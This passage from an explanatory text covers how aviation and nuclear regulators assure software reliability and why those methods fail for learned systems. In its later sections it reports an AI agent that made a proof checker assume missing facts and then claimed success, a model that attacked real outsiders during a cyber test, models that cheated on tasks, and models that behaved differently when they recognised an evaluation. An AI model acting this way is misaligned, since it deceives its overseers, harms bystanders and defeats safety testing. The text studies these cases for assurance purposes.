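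The programmers in the experiment were students, the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that other applications might give different results. But they also pointed out that the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused them of misdescribing it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such shared failures.

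Even a better experiment could not show that software versions fail independently at the level aviation needs. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

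Separate versions still help, and Airbus used two programs for the slats and flaps of its A310. Cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest in the idea, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But lower cost does not make failures independent, and versions written by the same AI model may well contain the same mistakes.

### Assurance levels in aviation

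The usual guideline for the development assurance of aviation software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers first identify the worst failure condition to which the software could contribute. The severity of that condition determines the software's level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developer must meet. One objective is to show that the code complies with its detailed requirements. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants who use the guideline to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

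The numbers below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, published by a company that sells software testing tools.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The higher levels also require more thorough tests of the code. For example, a program might deploy a thrust reverser only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Level B requires at least one test in which the program decides to deploy the reverser and one in which it decides not to. Testers could meet this requirement by pulling the lever in both tests, once on the ground and once in the air. A faulty program that ignored the lever would pass both.

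At Level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. That requires a third test, with the aircraft on the ground and the lever not pulled, which the faulty program would fail. For a decision with ten conditions, they need at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

### What links a level to a failure rate

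Rapita lists a failure rate beside each level, including one in a billion per hour for Level A. These rates are targets for the failure conditions, and nobody has measured them for the software. EASA explained, in reply to comments from Airbus and others on a proposed rule, that for development errors it treats "extremely improbable" as a level of confidence in the development process.

Little evidence connects that confidence to a failure probability. The targets for major and hazardous failure conditions differ by a factor of a hundred, and Rushby asked why the eight objectives added between those levels in the previous edition, DO-178B, should make software a hundred times more reliable. Under DO-178C, Level B has seven more objectives than Level C, and Level A has two more than Level B, although it requires independent checks on 12 more. The coverage tests cannot supply a failure probability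 either, because testers choose them to exercise the program's logic, whereas the 3/n rule needs inputs that occur as they would in service.

In a report for the FAA, NASA's Langley Research Center later tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Making the argument explicit lets critics examine each step, but does not provide the missing failure data. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had wasted two decades in which it could have recorded how well its methods worked.

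The service record is the best evidence that the process works. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated that if each of an airliner's 100 critical systems failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, roughly the best rate that testing could demonstrate, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was around 40 from all causes. Aircraft software is clearly much more reliable than testing could have shown beforehand, but the record does not show how much each objective contributes, or whether Level A software is a hundred times more reliable than Level B.

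The process also protects less well against mistakes in requirements, which Rushby considers the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. On the 737 MAX, for example, MCAS acted as Boeing had specified.

Leaving software out of the calculation can mislead designers too. In an example from Ashmore, an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails 1 time in 100 and the separate part 1 time in 100,000. Some analysts give the program an absurdly low failure rate, such as 1 in 10 million trillion trillion, which makes the separate part seem the only real danger. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the probability that it and its backup both fail is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the probability that the separate part fails, so the designers should work on the program and its backup first.

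### Digital protection in reactors

The NRC does not accept numerical reliability goals as the only way to show that a reactor's digital safety systems are reliable enough. Its main concern is a common-cause failure in which one programming fault disables every redundant channel. Under a 1993 policy, applicants assume that such a fault has disabled the digital protection system and work through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis. If the plant could not handle an accident safely without that system, they must provide a different means of protection. In 2023 the commissioners also let applicants use risk analysis to justify other measures.

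In aviation, by contrast, the required effort depends on the severity of a failure. The NRC makes applicants assume the failure, which limits the damage from faults that good development practice has missed. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures has a similar purpose, but aviation applicants rely more on development assurance to keep errors out of the code.

British reactor projects have set numerical targets for software-based protection. The target for Sizewell B was at most one failure in 10 million demands, and for the later UK EPR design it was one in a billion. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the target had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in showing that a system met it.

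A protection system is easier to test than a flight control system because it acts only when something goes wrong. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure support a claim of no more than 1 failure per 10,000 demands. Sizewell B's target would require 30 million demands without a failure, and the UK EPR's would require 3 billion.

### Giving credit for possible perfection

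Good development practice aims to produce code with no faults, so it makes more sense to treat it as evidence for perfection than for a particular failure rate. Bev Littlewood of City University in London proposed this around 2000. Software is perfect in this sense if it will never fail in its intended use, however long it runs. That is stronger than being correct, because a correct program may still follow a bad specification. An assessor who cannot be certain of perfection can give it a probability. Since perfect software never fails,

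P(software fails) = P(it fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

which can be no larger than P(imperfect).

If the invented fleet flies 90 million hours, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives a 9 percent chance of at least one failure. An assessor who is 91 percent sure that the software is perfect can give the same assurance without estimating a failure rate, and it holds however long the fleet flies. The two cases are not equally safe, though, because imperfect software might fail many times. The assessor therefore also needs evidence that any remaining fault would rarely cause a failure.

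Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, developed versions of the conservative method for evidence from testing, past projects and proofs.

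Take an assessor who is 90 percent sure that a program is perfect and has no other opinion, and who then sees it run for t hours without failing. The worst assumption about the remaining 10 percent is a fault that causes about one failure every t hours. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up in the test, and a rarer one would do less harm. Such a fault has a chance of e^(−1), or 37 percent, of escaping the test. The expected failure rate is therefore at most about

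(0.1 × 0.37 ÷ t) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039 ÷ t

To bring this down to one in a billion per hour, the program must run for 39 million hours without failure. An assessor who is 99 percent sure the program is perfect needs only 3.7 million hours, while one who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible needs a billion. A large simulator could run a few million hours, so starting with 99 percent confidence is a real improvement, but the assessor has to justify that confidence. By the formula for past successes, the development method would need to have produced 98 products, all of them faultless.

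Perfection is most plausible for simple programs. Many systems pair a complex main program with a simple monitor that can put the system in a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the probability that both fail is at most the probability that the main program fails multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Multiplying is valid even though two versions of a program do not fail independently, because whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which input arrives.

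The assessor's beliefs about the two programs may still be linked, for instance because the same misunderstood requirement could affect both. The textbook chapter on this approach gives each program a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and multiplies these to get 1 in a million. It then adds 1 in 100,000 for shared causes, which it says is the lowest figure the British nuclear industry may claim. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from shared causes.

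### Fixing faults as they appear

Bishop's reply to the testing limit depends on what happens after a failure. A worn part can fail again and again across a fleet, but once engineers find a software fault, they can remove it from every aircraft. Most failures also do not cause an accident, because a backup or the pilots intervene. If a program has N dangerous faults, each failure has a probability p_fix of leading to a successful repair, and each has a probability p_acc of causing an accident, then over the fleet's whole life

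expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a 10 percent chance of a successful repair after each failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. The expected totals for the fleet are about ten failures and 0.01 accidents if no aircraft flies while engineers attempt a repair. If aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Over 16 million flight hours, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours. Without repairs, the rate would be 100 per billion.

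The result depends heavily on p_acc. Two of the three 737 MAX crews that faced false MCAS activations crashed. If the true p_acc were close to two-thirds, about 0.67 accidents would be expected even if the fault were certain to be repaired after the first failure. Airlines also kept flying the aircraft for more than four months between the crashes. Bishop's argument works for failures that crews or backups almost always handle, so someone must first establish that they do.

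Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept such arguments, and that the first passengers could face a higher risk than later ones. He sensibly suggested using the argument to back up a claim that the code has no dangerous faults, because an accident is still unlikely even if that claim is wrong.

### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

The most direct way to support a claim that software is perfect is to prove mathematically that its code meets its specification. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, which had 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line. Kleppmann expected AI to make such proofs common, but noted that they were still unusual even for aircraft software.

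By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced this effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building a new proof framework. If both researchers had worked on it every day, that would be about 0.03 person-days per line, roughly a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The proof covers the compiled program running on a detailed model of the processor, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The verification also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

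Other projects reported savings too. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI proved up to 77.6 percent of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark. Experts using it wrote about 80 percent less of the proofs themselves. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. One encryption module took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of his modules, the agents proved only that the code would not crash or misuse memory, which is much easier than proving that it computes the right answer.

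*Vero*, a 2026 test of whether AI agents can build fully verified software, found that failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a failed attempt typically cost $53 and a successful one $43. Both are far less than the cost of years of expert labour.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key, and every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered when the program could not communicate with an independently written one. In another case, a human reviewer caught an agent that, unable to complete a proof, had told the checker to assume the missing facts and then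 reported success.

A proof also relies on underlying tools and models, which can have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the software that ran it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard processor model they used. Their theorem also limits what xv6 may output but doesn't guarantee that it will output anything, so the theorem would still hold if the kernel froze, a failure that could be catastrophic in a flight control program.

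Proofs that are easy to produce strengthen the case that software is perfect, but mostly by removing coding errors. If an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the requirements contain a dangerous mistake, a flawless proof that the code meets them cannot raise the probability of perfection above 99 percent. Certifiers can already give credit for such proofs under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets developers use them in place of some tests. Developers still need a specification precise enough to prove the software against, which they can write for a file system but not for a neural network that recognises runways.

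## Why the calculation breaks down for learned systems

A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by engineers. The methods for hardware and for software both have problems with such systems, but at different steps and to different degrees. A neural network that finds the runway in camera images is a good test case because its job is narrow and aviation engineers have studied it closely.

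*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how the network would fit into a landing system. For each runway in a picture, the network outputs the positions of the four corners and an estimate of its own uncertainty. Conventional software tracks the corners from one picture to the next and calculates the aircraft's position. The landing system also gets positions from GPS and the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground.

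The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. It repeats this through many layers, the last of which outputs the corner coordinates and uncertainties. There may be millions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Instead, during training, a program compares the output with the correct corners on labelled pictures and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

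### Listing what can go wrong

Engineers can carry out an ordinary functional hazard assessment for the runway detector. It can miss the runway, put the corners in the wrong place, or report a road as a runway. It can also understate its uncertainty, so that the rest of the system relies on a bad position. A missed runway is often less serious than a wrong position that looks plausible, because the crew can break off the landing. As with the windshear warning system, engineers can classify these failures without understanding how the detector works internally.

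The list is short because the output is only a few numbers. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can write any text and take many kinds of action on a computer, and its function is whatever the user asks for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on.

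Analysts could have listed "harms outsiders" as a possible failure beforehand. But that entry covers everything from a leaked file to a sabotaged power grid, so it has no single severity class and nobody could draw a useful fault tree for it. Splitting it into finer entries has no natural stopping point. The problem comes from the model's breadth of use, not from the network itself. A developer who restricts the same model to sorting incoming mail into ten folders can again list the possible failures.

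### Parts without failure rates

Suppose the top event in a fault tree is that the landing system accepts a wrong runway position. Any of three causes, joined by an OR gate, can produce it: the camera fails, the computer fails, or the neural network misreads a good image. Engineers can break the first two down into failures of parts such as connectors and memory chips, which have known failure rates.

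The third cause cannot be divided into smaller causes. When the network misplaces a corner, every weight still has the value that training gave it, and the computer has done the multiplication correctly. A weight has no failure modes of its own, because its effect depends on all the others, and no airline has a service record for it. So this branch of the tree ends in a single box, and the analyst needs a probability for the network as a whole.

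Analysts can try to estimate that probability by testing the system without examining its internal workings. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) did this for a runway detector in a simulator, counting a failure whenever the network missed the runway during an approach. The estimate required an assumption about how often each kind of approach occurs. For example, descent angles were assumed to follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree.

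Such a choice can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Under the assumed curve, a network that always fails on approaches steeper than 5 degrees, and only on those, would fail on about 1 approach in 32,000. If the standard deviation were 0.6 degrees instead, the same network would fail on about 1 in 2,300, or 14 times as often. Flight records can improve the assumption, but they contain few very steep approaches.

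### Requirements that nobody can trace

Under DO-178C, developers trace code back to requirements. A conventional runway finder might have one requirement to detect long straight edges and another to check that they converge, and a reviewer could point to the code for each. In a neural network, a reviewer cannot trace the requirement "recognise a runway" to particular weights, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error.

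The requirement is also vague. Engineers can specify how many pixels of error to allow in a corner's position, but they also have to define what counts as a runway, including whether to count one that is under fresh snow, half built, or closed and marked with large crosses. In practice, the definition comes from how the pictures are labelled, so a careless label makes the requirement wrong.

The coverage tests in DO-178C are nearly useless for neural networks. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single picture runs almost all of it. Engineers could replace the weights with random numbers and get about the same coverage from the same pictures, even though the network could no longer detect anything.

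*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) says that assurance for a network often rests on its score on held-out data, meaning pictures kept out of training, and that such a score cannot be sufficient. It proposes adding mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, and applies it to a network that locates runway corners. If engineers could show that a detector relies on the runway's edges and not on the hangars beside them, they would have a kind of evidence that no test score provides. They still would not have a failure rate, because they would need to find out how often relying on the edges leads to errors.

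### Three billion pictures

The 3/n rule requires 3 billion pictures without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the network gets fewer than 1 in a billion wrong. A processor that handles 1,000 pictures a second would finish in 35 days, so computing power is not the obstacle. But the rule holds only if the pictures are independent of each other, representative of real use and correctly labelled.

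Pictures from the same flight are not independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second during a three-minute approach produces 5,400 pictures of the same runway, in the same light, through the same smear on the lens. If the network handles one correctly, it will very probably handle the next, so the next adds little evidence. Three billion pictures amount to about 556,000 approaches. If those approaches were to 500 different runways, the strength of the evidence would depend on what makes the network fail.

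| If errors depend mainly on | Independent samples | 95 percent upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance features of each picture | 3 billion pictures | 1 in 1 billion pictures |
| Weather and light during the approach | 556,000 approaches | 1 in 185,000 approaches |
| The runway and its surroundings | 500 runways | 1 in 167 runways |

The last row is optimistic because it depends on the 500 runways being a random sample. Even then, the network could fail on 1 runway in 167, and an airline serving such a runway would encounter the failure on every landing there. Testers also do not know in advance which row applies.

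Even independent pictures support a bound only for the mix of conditions in the test. Let w be the largest factor by which any kind of picture is more common in use than in the test. Then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test

Suppose wet runways at night make up 1 in 1,000 of the test pictures but 1 in 10 of the pictures a northern airline's cameras take in winter. Then w is at least 100, and the bound weakens from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million at best. If an airport installs a type of runway light that the test pictures don't include, w is infinite and there is no bound. Engineers call such a change in conditions distribution shift.

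Regulators can limit the shift by approving the network only for a stated range of conditions, its operational design domain, such as daylight landings on listed runways with good visibility. This rules out the differences people have thought of, but the network may react to others, such as fresh tyre marks or a replacement lens with a slightly different tint. Nobody can calculate w without knowing which differences affect the network's output.

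The test pictures also need labels. If marking the corners takes ten seconds a picture, labelling 3 billion pictures takes about 4,200 person-years. If the labellers get 1 in 1,000 wrong, the test contains 3 million wrong labels, and testers have to separate the network's mistakes from the labellers'. Where the network has learned the labellers' mistake, its output matches the wrong label and nobody notices. A simulator provides perfect labels without human labour, but its pictures are only as representative as its programmers could make them.

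### Two networks with similar mistakes

Redundancy could make very low failure rates testable if the networks' errors were independent. Two networks that each get 1 picture in 100,000 wrong would then both be wrong on only 1 picture in 10 billion, and testers could check each network with 300,000 independent pictures.

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and separately trained networks have more in common than those programs did, because their developers often use the same public datasets and similar designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On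 questions with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design made more similar errors, but the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

The 60 percent figure comes from language models answering questions, so it does not carry over to runway networks. But it does show that networks from different companies can make the same mistakes. If the second runway network also misreads half the pictures that the first misreads, both are wrong on 1 picture in 200,000, and adding the second network has only halved the risk.

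The two networks together reach 1 in a billion only if the second shares no more than 1 in 10,000 of the first network's errors. To show that, testers would need to see about 30,000 errors by the first network, none of them shared by the second. At one error per 100,000 pictures, that takes about 3 billion pictures, as many as they needed without the second network.

Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding a second camera network. Low sun that dazzles a camera does not affect a radio beam, so comparing the network's position estimate with the instrument landing system's can expose errors that both camera networks would make. The benefit is smallest at airports without an instrument landing system, where a camera would be most useful.

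### Retraining

A test result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. When programmers change one function in an ordinary program, they can often work out which other functions depend on it and retest those. Further training can change every weight in a network, so engineers can't use a dependency diagram to find what needs retesting. If they train the detector on 5,000 new pictures of snowy runways, it will probably improve on snow but may get slightly worse on wet concrete.

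The earlier test is still some evidence about the new network, because the new network probably resembles the old one. Engineers can check how closely by running both on the same pictures, and they need to label only the pictures on which the two disagree. But even 1 disagreement in a million pictures is 1,000 times the permitted error rate, and every one of those changes might be for the worse. To carry the old bound over, engineers would have to show that harmful changes are rarer than 1 in a billion.

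The maker of a runway detector can freeze its weights before certification, but developers of general-purpose AI replace their models every few months, sometimes with large changes in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.1 took the improper shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent.

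### Models that may recognise a test

In the same experiment, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. The older version's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, but the newer version's fell from 34 to 7 percent. peralice called the work very tentative, and these results come from a single task. If they hold up, a tester who told the newer version about the test would measure about a fifth of the cheating rate found without that line.

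One concern with general-purpose models is that their behavior could differ systematically between evaluation and use. Apollo Research (2026) wrote that a system that can deceive and can tell when it is being evaluated could look harmless in the evaluation and act differently in use. A runway detector has no such ability, although its errors may differ between simulated and real pictures.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test,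 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The news report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times without a harmful act. The rate of harmful acts is then below about 1 in 3,300 by the 3/n rule. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 96 percent of the runs, and it behaves differently when it does, only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, and they support a bound of only 1 in 133. Those 400 runs may also be unusual cases that do not resemble real use.

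Evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they consider that they might be in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles when working as agents on long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.

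When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects, with some justification, that the company gave little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

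Conversely, a model can mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues reran simulated versions of the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Models from other developers gave similar results. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model reasoned that it was in one.

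Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

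### Estimating outputs that nobody has seen

When a failure is too rare to wait for, testers might be able to calculate its probability from the model itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turns this into a problem with checkable answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The problem is to estimate the probability that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, given a random input from a precisely defined source.

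The researchers used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even the most common of these tokens to appear.

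Two of their four methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose 1 input in a million contains a certain word, and the model outputs a particular token only after those inputs, 1 percent of the time. The tester draws inputs so that half contain the word, and the token now appears in 0.5 percent of runs. Inputs with the word are 500,000 times more common than they should be, so the tester divides by 500,000 and gets the correct probability, 1 in 100 million. If the search never finds the word, the method fails and gives an estimate of zero.

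The other two methods did not search for such inputs. The better one split the network's internal state just before the output into two parts, recorded both for each run, and combined every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion artificial states, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs. This works only if the two parts are independent, which is the same assumption engineers make about two pumps joined by an AND gate.

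Importance sampling performed best, followed by the recombining method. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The methods were ranked after an adjustment that used the known true probabilities, which a safety assessor would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, went back to the same small models and the same range of probabilities with a scoring rule that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. The recombining method avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of the survivors and repeats. The probability is the product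 of the shares that survive:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Nine stages at 1 in 10 each would give 1 in a billion. The staged method's estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the recombining method, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the large errors to the distribution they had assumed for the internal states, which did not match the real one in its tails. The recombining method, which errs high, scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, and a regulator might reasonably prefer it.

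Other researchers moved towards more realistic outputs in 2026. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues for estimating how often one fixed question draws a harmful answer. The method alters a model's internal activity to make unsafe answers common, then reweights them as in importance sampling. Dorman and colleagues sample whole answers instead of single tokens. Wu and colleagues estimated how often rare outputs occur without sampling, but for untrained networks with random weights.

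A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied full-sized Claude models and tried to predict how high this probability would be for the worst of many future queries. They measured it for each query in a small test set and extrapolated from the ten highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that if p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in n.

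For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of drawing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, a drop of one third. If the trend continues, −ln p falls to 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. The chance for the worst in 100,000 is then about 1 in 60, so users will soon see a harmful answer even though no tester has seen one.

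They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but not for an airliner's safety analysis, where the FAA tolerates an error of a factor of three.

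Nobody has yet estimated probabilities as small as those in the small-model work for models as realistic as those Jones and colleagues tested. Jones and colleagues think their curve could extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only over about a thousandfold increase, and always with new queries from the same source as the old ones. The forecast may not hold against attackers, who change their queries when the old ones fail. It would also fail for a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret password, because its responses to queries without the password show no trend that would predict its response to one with it.

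### What better methods could change

Some of these obstacles would remain even with perfect tools. Testing cannot bound the failure rate in conditions it leaves out, so any very small estimate of that rate depends partly on an assumption about how untested cases resemble tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point about ordinary software, but there an engineer can at least read the code that handles an untested case. Engineers will also never have a complete list of hazards for an open-ended function.

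The single box in the fault tree is different because it reflects how little anyone understands about what trained networks compute. Engineers can inspect every weight, but they cannot yet identify the separate steps by which a network finds a runway. If interpretability research made that possible, analysts could draw the steps as branches under the box and test each one. Interpretability might also show which behaviour retraining had left unchanged. Estimates of rare outputs are also limited by technique, at least when the inputs come from a fixed and known source, although nobody has shown that these estimates will work on models thousands of times larger.

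Test recognition, where an agent detects that it is being tested, is harder to classify. Testers can replay tasks recorded from real use, so the test initially looks exactly like real use. But once the agent does something the original agent did not do, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Testers then have to simulate the rest, and the agent may notice the difference. They can't safely let dangerous actions happen for real, so the more dangerous an action is, the more they have to rely on simulation.

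## What is accepted for learned systems instead

Aviation regulators have not found a way to show that a learned system meets the one-in-a-billion target, so for now they keep such systems out of functions that must meet it. For less critical functions, they are adapting development assurance to cover how a system is trained. Engineers can also prove that a network has certain properties, add a simple monitor that can override it, or collect evidence from its use in service.

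### Learning assurance

EASA's version of development assurance for machine learning is "learning assurance", a set of planned checks meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model will work on new data. EASA developed the idea further in a concept paper in March 2024. Reviewers can ask where a network's data came from even if they cannot trace its weights to requirements.

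The developer first defines the operational design domain. For a runway detector, that might cover listed runways, descent angles from 2.5 to 4 degrees, and visibility above 5 kilometres. The developer then shows that the training and test pictures represent those conditions, that the labels are right, and that the network performs as well after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

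EASA does not prescribe a method for defining the domain. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that records both the range of each condition and how often its values occur. Even when the domain is well defined, the data has gaps. Ten conditions, each split into ten ranges, give 10 billion combinations, so someone has to decide which combinations matter.

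EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data used to check it. One standard bound applies to any network that is fixed before testing. With n independent test pictures and 95 percent confidence,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(20) ÷ 2n)

For a million pictures the second term is about 0.12 percent, so a network that misreads 0.1 percent of them has a true error rate of at most 0.22 percent. That is useful for an advisory tool. Reducing the second term to one in a billion would take 1.5 billion billion pictures, far more than the 3 billion error-free pictures that the 3/n rule requires. Other bounds use the training data and the network's complexity, but for large networks they often exceed 100 percent, which makes them uninformative. All of these bounds assume that new pictures come from the same mix of conditions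 as the old ones.

EASA acknowledged that it had no agreed way to show compliance with several of its harder objectives at the highest assurance levels. It therefore said it would initially accept no learned parts at Levels A or B, which cover software that could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure condition. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to Level D.

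The 3/n rule shows why Level C is a sensible limit. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them | Learned parts accepted at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours | Yes |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks | Yes, if trained on labelled data |
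| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years | No |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years | No |

At Levels C and D, a manufacturer could in principle measure the failure rate directly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous summary of EASA's newer draft guidance, describes "shadow operations", in which the learned system runs in real conditions to gather data. These could supply the operating hours needed. If the system has no control over the aircraft, its mistakes do no harm, but the trial also cannot show how pilots would respond to its advice.

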